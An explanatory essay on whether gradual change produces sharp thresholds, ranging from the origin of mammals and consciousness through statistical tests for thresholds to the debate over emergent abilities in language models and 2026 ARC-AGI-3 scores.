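2. There have only ever been finitely many mammals.
3. If there has been even one mammal, then its mother, its grandmother and so on without end were all mammals, which contradicts the second premise.

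This is the argument of the heap with generations in place of grains. In classical logic, rejecting the first premise means accepting that some mammal had a mother who wasn't a mammal. Dennett advised against searching for that mother. We don't need to draw a line between mammals and non-mammals to know that, over millions of years, animals that clearly weren't mammals gave rise to animals that clearly were, with a great many in between that are hard to classify.

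Biologists have tried to define exactly where mammals begin. One traditional test is the jaw joint, which connects different bones in mammals than in reptiles. But *Morganucodon*, a small animal that lived about 200 million years ago, had both joints. Many biologists instead count as mammals only the last common ancestor of all living mammals, from platypuses to people, and its descendants. This definition is more exact, but it makes the start of the mammals depend on which lines of descent happened to survive, which nobody could have known at the time.

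Malcolm Pollack, a blogger, uses Dennett's argument against philosophers who see an unbridgeable gap between inert matter and minds that can think about things. He sees no reason why meaning couldn't have arisen gradually as organisms became more complex. The mammal example shows that a property can arise without an identifiable first owner, but not that every property did.

### What hindsight adds

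Dennett gave a similar account of how species begin. Suppose a storm carries a few birds to an island. At first they are no different from the birds they left behind, and most groups like this die out or rejoin the others. If their descendants become a separate species, biologists will later identify the separation as the start of that species. Even someone who examined every bird on the day of the storm could not have known that a new species was beginning, because that depended on what happened later.

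His clearest example is "Mitochondrial Eve", the most recent woman from whom everyone now alive descends through mothers alone. She was probably not remarkable in her lifetime. She has the title because every other female line from her time has since died out, and if more lines die out, the title may pass to a woman who lived later. Philosophers call this a *Cambridge change*, in which a new description becomes true of something that need not have changed in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a boy who becomes a brother when his mother has a second son.

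History contains many descriptions like this. Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have recorded that the Thirty Years' War had begun, even if they had known everything that happened that year. The description is partly about what came afterwards, so people had to wait to find out whether it was true, although later events didn't change what happened in 1618.

Sometimes hindsight only supplies missing evidence. Somebody who finds an older fossil with a mammal's jaw learns something that was already true when the animal was alive. Often we also have to wait to see whether a change lasts. In December 2008, the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier. It had needed time to collect figures, but a recession also has to last more than a few months, so even perfect figures in December 2007 would not have been enough to identify one.

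Sometimes hindsight only brings agreement about how to use a word. If everyone comes to call the 500th man in the row "tall", they haven't discovered anything about him.

Dating a gradual change can involve both discovery and convention. Latin became Italian, although no mother spoke Latin to a child who answered in Italian. We now know that the speech of Italy drifted so far from Latin that a Roman would not have understood it, but nobody could have been sure this would happen when the drift began. If historians agree on a particular century for the change, though, their agreement is partly convention.

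We can test what hindsight adds to a date by imagining an observer who knew every fact about the world at the time. If she could have given the date, later people only learned facts that were already true. If she would also have needed to know the future, the description depends on consequences. If even knowing the thing's whole future wouldn't have been enough, the date reflects a later decision about how to use a word. Brockman has suggested that people may date AGI in hindsight, and this test applies to any date they choose.

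### Could consciousness have come gradually?

A gradual process can produce a property that appears all at once. The girl grows continuously, but at any moment she is either at least 150 cm tall or she isn't. Similarly, a random network that is nearly connected is still not connected. So the fact that brains evolved in small steps does not prove that consciousness did.

Consciousness here means having experiences of any kind, such as seeing red or feeling pain. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to have them. Experiences can be dim, brief or simple, but a dim experience is still an experience, just as somebody with one penny has some money. A borderline case would be stranger, because it would be neither clearly true nor clearly false that there was any experience at all.

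Michael Antony argues that we can't conceive of a borderline conscious state. We can easily imagine a borderline bald man by picturing thin hair. But when we try to imagine borderline consciousness, we picture a faint or confused experience, which is a clear case of consciousness.

Jonathan Simon argues more formally that "conscious" has no borderline cases. He claims that for any borderline case of any word, there is a description that would show a competent speaker why it is borderline. He appeals to *zombies*, imaginary beings that are physically identical to conscious people but have no experiences. If we can conceive of zombies, we can't tell from a physical description alone whether experience is present, absent or somewhere in between. A description in terms of experience doesn't help, because it already describes something conscious.

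Both arguments rely on a risky inference from what we can conceive or describe to what can exist. Even if no physical description lets us recognise a borderline case, this might be because we understand so little about how brains produce experience.

The claim that consciousness has no borderline cases also conflicts with evolution. If it is true, and some of our distant ancestors were not conscious, then there was a first conscious animal whose mother had no experiences. Yet their brains would have been about as similar as those of any other mother and daughter.

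Michael Tye addresses this conflict in *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021). He finds it hard to believe that consciousness has borderline cases, and equally hard to believe that it appeared at a single step. He proposes that its basic element, which he calls consciousness*, has no borderline cases and never appeared, because the smallest parts of matter already have it. Brains that can represent the world and use those representations evolved gradually, and their organisation can have borderline cases.

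Tye avoids the conflict, but his solution has serious problems. We have no independent evidence that particles have the feature he attributes to them. He also has to explain how this feature of countless particles becomes part of one animal's experience of a colour or a pain.

Eric Schwitzgebel argues that borderline consciousness exists. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious things, or there are cases in between. The first is absurd, since we have experiences. He rejects the second and third on the assumption that consciousness is a natural property of some complex systems. The differences among animals, and between the stages of an animal's development, look too gradual for a sharp line. That leaves cases in between, and he thinks some simple animals, or people slowly waking up, might be examples.

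He replies to Antony that people who try to imagine a borderline case are attempting something impossible. They want to know what it would be like to be in that state, but if there were clearly something it was like, the state would be clearly conscious. They would therefore fail whether or not borderline cases exist. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the claim that such cases are inconceivable.

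Small steps sometimes have large effects, as they do at a fold, but that alone doesn't establish a sharp line. The system still passes through the states in between, only quickly, and if consciousness depended on such a change, those states might be borderline cases. A defender of the sharp line needs a property like being connected, which a network either has or lacks and can gain from one more link. Nobody has identified a property of brains that works like this and shown that consciousness depends on it.

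Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore more convincing for anyone who shares his view that consciousness is a natural product of complex systems. People who reject that view can accept Tye's answer or another. If there was a first conscious animal, hindsight won't help us find it, because the shape of a fossil skull doesn't show whether the animal felt anything.

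## How can data show whether a threshold exists?

Unlike the origin of consciousness, many gradual changes have produced plenty of data. To look for a natural threshold in them, a researcher needs a control variable, which changes gradually, and a *response variable*, whose change would show that a transition had happened. For Fermi's pile, these were the number of layers and the foil reading. A sudden rise in a graph of the response variable against the control variable does little to prove that a threshold exists.

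The S-shaped curve y = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, rising from 0.12 to 0.88 as x goes from −2 to 2. It looks like a step on a graph that runs from x = −100 to 100, but almost like a straight line on one that runs from −1 to 1. Every S-curve has a middle where it is steepest, and that middle looks like a step if the graph covers a wide enough range.

Exponential growth can mislead people even though its curve has no steep middle section. A quantity that doubles every year always seems to take off near the right-hand edge of the graph. Extending the graph from 2010 to 2020 moves the apparent take-off from shortly before 2010 to shortly before 2020.

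### Comparing curves

A better method is to fit a smooth curve, a bent line (two straight lines that meet at a point) and a step (one constant value followed by another) to the same data. The researcher sets some measurements aside before she starts, then checks which of the three predicts them best. She tests on separate measurements because a more flexible curve nearly always fits the original data better, whether or not it describes the real process.

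Suppose that y = x², which has no bend and no jump, and that she measures y without error at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10. She also measures it at x = 12, where y is 144, and sets that result aside. These are the best fits of each type:

| Curve | Total squared error on the 11 points | Prediction for x = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 2,541 | 73.5 |
| Straight line | 858 | 105 |
| Bent line | 60 | 128 |
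| Smooth curve (a quadratic) | 0 | 144 |

The bent line bends at x = 5 and has 93% less error than the straight line. A researcher who compared only those two would report a threshold at x = 5, even though nothing happens there. Even the step, which is the worst fit of the four, accounts for 79% of the variation in y.

Measurements contain errors, so no curve will predict them perfectly, and she should repeat the test with different points set aside. The evidence favours a threshold if a step or a bent line predicts those points clearly better than any reasonable smooth curve, and if the break stays in about the same place each time.

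The method can still mislead her. If she has measurements only from well below and well above the supposed threshold, a step and a steep S-curve will fit equally well, and she needs data from in between. She may also find a false break by testing many possible locations. With 50 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower but still well above 5%. She may also have failed to try the right smooth curve.

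### Jumps in technology

The choice of curve made a big difference in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which looked at whether past technologies improved in jumps, as a guide to whether AI might. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivered ahead of schedule:

size of jump = (new value − last value)/(earlier progress per year) − years since the last value.

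Suppose a technology had been gaining 2 points a year when it scored 600 five years ago, and it now scores 800. The 200-point gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the old rate had been 20 points a year, the same gain would be a jump of only five years, below the study's ten-year minimum. The measure therefore gives very large values when the earlier trend was nearly flat.

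AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and studied 38 trends. Twenty of these contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of the earlier trends were so irregular that it was hard to say what to expect next, so the researchers also judged whether each jump clearly broke with the past. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a hundred years. Because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these figures probably overstate how common jumps are. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump of more than ten years.

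One of the ten events was the launch of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship that was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that heads towards infinity at a definite date. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola wasn't a sensible forecast, since it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but the comparison shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the trend people expected.

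Whether data show a jump also depends on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a 140-character message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

A jump in one variable sometimes comes from a threshold in another. Ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic until 1919, when two pilots made the first non-stop flight at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for the crossing until their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. Then years of gradual improvement in speed showed up all at once. Somebody who had tracked the speed and range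 of planes separately might have seen the jump coming.

All these trends use the calendar as the control variable, which is a serious limitation because dates don't cause anything. An abrupt change may only reflect somebody's decision. Grace thinks the *Great Eastern* was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a ship would be good. Nuclear weapons are a better candidate for a natural threshold. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They rely on a chain reaction, which has a threshold at k = 1, although the size of the jump also reflects how much more energy nuclear reactions release than chemical ones.

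### Two kinds or one dimension?

Psychologists often want to know whether people with a disorder differ in kind from everyone else or are only further along a scale that includes everyone. A graph of one symptom may not settle this, because two overlapping groups can produce a single hump. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his co-workers developed *taxometric analysis*, a method for examining how several symptoms vary together, and called a real kind a *taxon*. According to *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, a taxon has distinct boundaries, whereas a dimension needs a conventional cut-off. The method is meant to distinguish a natural threshold from one set by convention.

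In its simplest form, the analysis needs three indicators, such as scores for symptoms A, B and C. Suppose a disease raises each score by 2 points on average. Suppose also that the three scores are unrelated among people who have the disease, and unrelated among people who don't. The researcher then takes these steps:

1. She puts everyone in order of their score on C and divides them into slices.
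2. Within each slice, she calculates the *covariance* of A and B, which measures how far the two scores rise and fall together.
3. She plots the covariance for each slice, from the lowest scores on C to the highest.

In the lowest slice almost nobody has the disease, and in the highest almost everybody does, so A and B are nearly unrelated in both. In a middle slice, the people with the disease tend to score high on both A and B, and the others tend to score low on both. If a share p of the slice has the disease, the covariance is

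p × (1 − p) × 2 × 2.

This is 0.04 when p is 1%, 0.36 when it is 10% and 1 when it is 50%, and it falls back to 0.04 at 99%. The graph therefore peaks at the slice where the two groups are equally common.

Now suppose there is no disease, and all three scores reflect a single trait plus random variation. People in the same slice still differ in the trait, so A and B still rise and fall together. But people differ by about the same amount in every slice, at least if the scores follow a bell curve, so the graph is roughly flat.

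Other versions of the method look for different shapes. One, called MAMBAC, ranks people on one indicator, cuts the ranking at each point in turn, and compares the average of another indicator on the two sides. If there are two kinds of people, the difference should be largest where the cut separates them best, so a graph of the differences should look like an upside-down U. *Minimization of Childhood Maltreatment Is Common and Consequential* lists this shape among the signs of a taxon. Researchers usually run several versions and check whether they agree.

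Researchers used to judge these graphs mostly by eye. Since 2007 they have increasingly used an index that compares each graph with graphs from two sets of simulated data, one containing two kinds and the other a single dimension. A score of 0.5 means that the real graph resembles both equally. A score below 0.45 supports a single dimension, and a score above 0.55 supports two kinds.

Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. Of these, 240 favoured a dimension, 53 (16.7%) favoured two kinds and 24 were ambiguous. Among another 185 findings from articles that did not use the index, 57.8% favoured two kinds.

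The contrast was greatest in the area where Meehl had started, the question of whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a separate kind. On schizotypy, a group of related personality traits, 29 of the 33 findings made without the index favoured two kinds, compared with one of the 11 that used it. The newer findings, which used the index, deserve more trust because in tests on simulated data, where the right answer was known, the index was correct 99.4% of the time when researchers averaged it over several versions of the method.

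The index does sometimes indicate two kinds. Haslam and colleagues named biological sex, autism, problem gambling and a few others as plausible cases. But for most of these, other researchers had repeated the result only once.

Even with the index, how researchers choose their sample can create a false kind. If they combine patients from a clinic with healthy volunteers recruited elsewhere, they may leave out most of the people in the middle. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of autism, attention disorders and language disorders. Most of the autism studies supported two kinds, but many of them had merged samples in this way. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single dimension and merged samples from it, the analysis consistently found two kinds that weren't there. Haslam and colleagues found no clear link between merged samples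 and the index in their larger collection, so it is uncertain how many published results this affects.

### Thresholds in ecosystems

Combining data can also hide a threshold. Imagine 100 lakes that each turn suddenly from clear to murky at a different level of pollution, one at level 1, another at level 2 and so on up to 100. The number of murky lakes rises in a straight line as pollution increases, even though every lake has a sharp threshold.

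Environmental policy often relies on thresholds to set safe limits on damage. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) searched for thresholds in 4,601 measured effects from 36 meta-analyses. The data came from field experiments and observations on pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species. Each measurement compared a disturbed ecosystem with an undisturbed one.

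They ran three tests on each of the 36 sets of data:

- Did the response change as the pressure increased? It did in 23 sets, but a smooth slope would pass this test too.
- Did the spread of responses change? It should widen if some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others haven't. The spread changed in eight sets, but only three of these fitted the pattern that a threshold would produce.
- Did the responses form two separate clusters? They didn't in any of the sets.

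The team then tried the same tests on simulated data. The tests worked well on clean data, but random variation soon hid real thresholds, and the test for two clusters failed first. Hillebrand and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the study doesn't show that ecosystems lack thresholds. Their stronger argument is that if nobody can find thresholds in this much data, officials can't use them to decide which pressures are safe. Ecosystems sometimes changed more than fivefold even under the weakest pressures, so a belief in safe levels could lead people to ignore serious damage.

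In a 2021 reply in the same journal, other environmental scientists argued that there is extensive evidence of thresholds in individual ecosystems, and that a study combining many ecosystems can't refute that evidence because their thresholds may lie in different places. They also thought an uncertain threshold is still worth knowing about. In experiments where people shared a resource, those who knew it had a threshold managed to avoid crossing it. Officials can also set a limit based on how much change is acceptable, without claiming that anything sudden happens at that limit.

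The reply is right about combined data, as the lake example shows. But officials still face the practical problem that Hillebrand and colleagues raised, because evidence that some lakes have thresholds doesn't show where the threshold is in a particular lake. To find that out, researchers need a long record of that lake or of others very like it.

### Early-warning signals

A long record may also reveal a threshold before the system crosses it. In the system with two valleys, x settles back more slowly after a small push as the valley gets shallower. The displacement shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. This rate is 2 at r = 0, so the displacement falls to about 37% of its original size in 0.5 units of time. The same decline takes about 1.2 units at r = 0.3 and about 5.3 units at r = 0.38, just before the fold.

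If small random disturbances keep hitting the system, slower recovery also lets them build up. The variance of x, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, grows in proportion to the recovery time, so it is about ten times as large at r = 0.38 as at r = 0. Researchers who can't disturb a system on purpose therefore look for rising variance, or for each value becoming more like the one just before it.

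These signals can give false alarms. Variance also rises when the disturbances get bigger, for example when the weather becomes stormier, even if the system is no less stable. Slower recovery is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that a jump is coming. Fermi's pile also recovered more slowly near its threshold, and then crossed it without a jump.

Hindsight can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. If a researcher examines only records that ended in a collapse, she will find some where the variance rose beforehand by chance. She also needs to check how often it rises in records where nothing collapsed.

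A large enough shock can push x over the hill without any warning, while r is still 0 and the recovery time is normal. Even without such a shock, most of the slowing comes late. At r = 0.3, the system is more than three quarters of the way from r = 0 to the fold, but it takes only a little over twice as long to recover as at r = 0.

### A jump that wasn't there

Even very strong numerical evidence for a jump can be misleading. In an ordinary random network, the giant cluster grows continuously from zero. In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas suggested picking two possible links at random at each step and adding only one of them. Under the *product rule*, the network gets the link for which the sizes of the two clusters it would join have the smaller product. This favours small clusters and delays the giant one.

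In 2009 Achlioptas and two colleagues reported simulations in which the largest cluster seemed to grow suddenly after the delay. In a network of n nodes, it grew from at most √n nodes to at least n/2 as no more than 2n^(2/3) links were added. In a network of a million nodes, that is growth from 1,000 nodes to 500,000 with at most 20,000 added links. The researchers called their numerical evidence conclusive and conjectured that the transition was discontinuous.

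*Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) recounts that other researchers soon noticed that the cluster sizes near the threshold followed power laws, which was odd because power laws are typical of continuous transitions. Da Costa and colleagues (2010) then offered an explanation in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They studied a similar rule and calculated that the size of the giant cluster is proportional to the distance past the threshold raised to the power of about 0.0555.

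This curve is continuous but extremely steep. In an ordinary random network the power is 1, so halving the distance to the threshold halves the size of the giant cluster. With a power of 0.0555, the distance must shrink by a factor of more than 250,000 to halve the cluster, and by a factor of about 10¹⁸ to reduce it to a tenth. Because links can only be added whole, the distance can't be made that small in a network with far fewer than 10¹⁸ nodes.

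Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, objected that this explanation was not a proof, because it began by assuming that the transition was continuous. They supplied a proof themselves, which covers the product rule and every other rule of this type. It relies on two facts about clusters of at least k nodes:

- If such clusters contain a sizeable share of the network, some of them will merge into a giant cluster after a number of links proportional to n/k.
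- Clusters of about k nodes tend to survive for a similar number of links before they join others.

Suppose the giant cluster jumped from almost nothing to half the network. A few links can't join that many nodes from tiny clusters, so many nodes would have to be in medium-sized clusters just before the jump. If a large share of nodes had been in clusters of about k nodes, some of those clusters would still be there at the moment of the jump. The same would be true of every other range of sizes that had held a large share. But the shares still there at the jump can't add up to more than 100%, so only a limited number of ranges could ever have held a large share. For large k, the nodes about to join the giant cluster would therefore have to be in clusters far bigger than k. Clusters that big would have merged into a giant one before the supposed jump, which is a contradiction.

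The simulations were right about the networks they covered. A network of a million nodes changes very quickly under the product rule, abruptly enough for most practical purposes. The mistake was to conclude that the change would still be a jump in an infinitely large network.

### A checklist

People who claim that a system has a natural threshold should be able to say how their evidence does on each of these points:

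| Check | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers named the control variable before they looked for a break. | Necessary, unless they confirm the break with new data | A search through enough variables and cut-offs will find a break somewhere. |
| The change is still abrupt under other reasonable scales and metrics. | Necessary | A pass mark can turn a smooth improvement into a sudden success. |
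| Independent measures change at the same point. | Supporting | This makes a fault in one measure unlikely, but a real threshold may affect only one thing. |
| There is a gap, or there are two clusters, between the states. | Supporting | Missing data can create a gap, and some real transitions have none. |
| A known mechanism explains the change and predicts where it happens. | Supporting, but very strong | A threshold can be real before anyone understands it. |
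| Undoing the last step does not undo the change (hysteresis). | Necessary only if the proposed mechanism predicts it | A system with two valleys should show it, but a chain reaction need not. |

The check on scales and metrics needs some judgement, because a strange enough scale can make any slope look steep or shallow. Stretching the scale continuously can't remove a true jump, though, since two separate values stay separate. Much of the argument over sudden abilities in language models is about whether the choice of metric makes them look sudden.

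Fermi's pile does well on these checks. His group chose the control variable in advance and understood the mechanism, and whether a chain reaction can sustain itself doesn't depend on the units of measurement. The pile showed no gap or hysteresis, but this kind of threshold doesn't need either. The *Great Eastern* fails both of the checks that always apply. Its only control variable was the date, and comparing it with a different curve shrinks its lead from 400 years to 11 or 13.

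## Do the abilities of AI models appear suddenly?

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers improve it by scaling it up, which means giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training text and more computation. As they do this, its average prediction error falls smoothly. But *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that some abilities don't improve smoothly. The paper called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. According to the paper, such abilities couldn't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

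Their general definition, which *Emergence* (2025) reproduces, sounds much like Engels: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior."

Much of their evidence came from *few-shot prompting*, in which a researcher shows a model a few solved examples and then asks a new question, without further training. They presented results on eight such tasks from five families of models, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, above which they did much better. This worried AI safety researchers. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous abilities might also appear suddenly, so tests on smaller models would give no warning.

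### The metric objection

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that the jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appeared on metrics such as exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. But the probability that a model assigned to each correct word or digit rose smoothly.

Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how far each one was from the right answer, and the jumps turned into steady improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They also made new "emergent abilities" appear in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

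To see the arithmetic behind the objection, suppose an answer takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p³⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 of 30 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 27 of 30 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 28.5 of 30 | 0.21 |
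| 0.99 | 29.7 of 30 | 0.74 |

The model's score rises from 80% to 99% with partial credit, and from nearly 0% to 75% with exact match.

A small test makes this look even more sudden. On 100 questions, a model with p = 0.80 has about an 88% chance of getting none right, in which case it would seem to have no ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 12 right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models arithmetic tests with more questions, they found that even small models did better than chance.

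But compounding has limits as an explanation. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computation halves the chance of a mistake in each step. As that chance falls from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, the chance of a perfect answer on a 30-step task rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21%, 47% and 69%. Raising the chance of a perfect answer from 5% to 95% takes nearly six tenfold increases in computation. A 300-step task needs about the same number, though it has to start from a better model. This is a coarse threshold in the mathematicians' sense. If a model with ten times the computation went from almost no perfect answers to almost all of them, then either its chance of a mistake in each step fell by much more than half or something other than compounding was involved.

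### Does the metric invent the jump?

All-or-nothing scoring is right for some purposes. Someone multiplying two long numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit, and a company that wants to leave a program unattended needs every step to work. For these users, the rise from 4% to 74% is a real change in what they can do with the model. Someone who wants a first draft of a translation can correct a few mistakes, so the smoother measure is more accurate for that purpose.

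Still, the point at which the model becomes useful depends on the length of the task, so this change isn't a natural threshold in the model. A model has an even chance of finishing a 30-step task when p is about 97.7%, but for a 300-step task p has to be about 99.77%.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether we should still call an ability emergent if it jumps on a binary metric but grows smoothly on a finer one. This is partly a question about the word. Such an ability can still fit Wei and his colleagues' definition, since small models can't reliably do the task and large ones can. But it may be predictable. A researcher who saw p rise from 0.80 to 0.90 could have forecast success on the whole task while the exact-match score was still close to zero.

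The model size at which an ability seems to appear also depends on how researchers test for it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that fine-tuning, a little extra training on a particular task, can bring out abilities that smaller models already had but that prompting didn't reveal. A few-shot test, which only gives the model a few examples in the prompt, can therefore make an ability seem to appear first in a larger model than it actually does.

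### Jumps during training

The choice of metric doesn't explain every apparent jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating emergence as a claim about a particular series of models and a particular measurement, which means naming a control variable and a response variable. In the best-documented jumps, researchers follow one model as it learns, so the control variable is training time.

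One such jump involves *induction heads*. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, which contain attention heads that let them draw on earlier words in a text. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current word appeared and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it there. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" comes up.

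Catherine Olsson and colleagues found in 2022 that induction heads form during a short period early in training. During that period, models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. The researchers measured this improvement by prediction error, which gives partial credit, so harsh scoring can't explain it. The mechanism is also known, and two separate measurements change together. The formation of induction heads therefore fits the checks for a natural threshold well.

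Alethea Power and colleagues described *grokking* in 2022, after training small networks on incomplete tables of arithmetic. A network would soon learn every example it had seen, while still doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later it would suddenly start getting the unseen ones right. In one experiment this took about a thousand times as many training steps as memorising the examples. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes grokking from *abrupt learning*, in which the error on the training examples stays level for a while and then suddenly drops.

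Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked a form of addition in which the numbers start again at zero after 112. It had learned to add by using waves, and the mechanism for this had been growing steadily before the network's answers improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes more generally that an ability can appear suddenly even though the mechanisms beneath it develop gradually. It therefore uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift, without assuming that the shift is discontinuous. This meaning is much weaker than the one physicists use, so readers should check which one a paper uses.

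*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* adds evidence about what causes abilities to appear suddenly in ordinary language models. Its experiments used *patching*, which means overwriting some of the values inside a model while it runs. Patching a small set of attention heads brought out abilities before the model would have acquired them by itself. Apparently the model already had most of what it needed and lacked only the right pattern of attention, much as a set of AND and OR gates needs only NOT gates to compute any logical function.

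The paper also helps explain why a jump over training time can look like a jump over model size. When a model acquires the missing pattern depends partly on chance, but larger models acquire such patterns faster on average. Suppose a small model takes an average of ten training runs' worth of time to acquire the pattern, a medium model takes one run and a large model takes 0.3 of a run. If a model that lacks the pattern is equally likely to acquire it at any moment, about 10% of small models, 63% of medium ones and 96% of large ones will have it when training ends.

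The average over many models therefore rises smoothly with size. But training a large model is expensive, so researchers usually have only one of each size. They will probably see no ability in the small model and full ability in the large one, and may conclude that there is a critical size in between. They could check this by training the same model again from a different random starting point, or *seed*.

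Jumps like these are also compatible with a smooth overall curve. In the *quantization model* of Eric Michaud and colleagues, a language model learns many separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so its total error falls smoothly. In the same way, the number of murky lakes rose in a straight line although each lake changed suddenly. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which words tend to come in pairs, then learned longer phrases, and only later formed induction heads. But a stage can begin gradually, so finding stages doesn't by itself show sharp thresholds between them.

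### Jumps over size and data

Some thresholds do depend on a model's size. A transformer processes text in successive layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage.

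This result is a good counterexample to the idea that every such jump comes from scoring. A network with too few layers can't solve the task, no matter how much it is trained. But layers come in whole numbers, so adding one to a shallow network is a large step. The result also doesn't show that the jumps on Persian questions or word puzzles had the same cause. Showing that would require working out how many layers those tasks need and checking that models begin to succeed at that number.

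A threshold can also appear when companies compress a model, which they often do by storing its parameters less precisely. The control variable is then numerical precision, and the number of parameters stays the same. The 2025 survey reports that performance holds up under mild compression and then collapses past a certain point, which comes later for larger models because they have more redundancy.

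When the control variable is data, the most natural comparison is a random network that gains a giant component. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists *percolation*, the mathematics of such networks, among the models of emergence that researchers can solve. In a percolation model of learning, the nodes might be things and their properties, with links between those that appear together in the training data. The system can only repeat what it has seen while the connected clusters are small. Once a giant component forms, the system can connect most things to most others and handle combinations that were not in its training data.

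This would explain why a little extra data might have a large effect. But percolation doesn't predict a jump from nothing to full ability, because the giant component grows continuously from zero. To explain a leap with this model, researchers have to show that their curve has the predicted kink and that the kink moves as predicted when they change the data.

### ARC-AGI-3

New releases are much harder to interpret than training runs, because companies change many things at once between models. The most dramatic rise of 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation published in March. Players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games.

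A model needs a *harness* to play, which is the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms. The July scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*, the Claude Opus 4.8 score is from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the latest score is from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

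| Date in 2026 | Model with the best score so far | Score on the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (as rescored) | 0.50% |
| By early July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change", although it did not claim that Astra was AGI.

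Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that each level's score is the ratio of human actions to AI actions, squared and capped at 100%. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, not 10%. If it goes from using four times as many actions as a person to twice as many, and then to the same number, its score for the level rises from about 6% to 25% to 100%.

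The scale also has a floor and a ceiling, so even steady progress would probably look fastest in the middle. Converting each score to odds is one way to allow for this. A score of 0.50% is odds of 1 to 199, 30.16% is about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% is about 1.7 to 1. Between the launch and late July, the odds roughly tripled every month. From then until Astra, they grew by a factor of about 2.7 a month, so on this scale Astra continued the trend. Fable 5.2's score implies that the odds grew more slowly after September, by a factor of about 1.5 a month.

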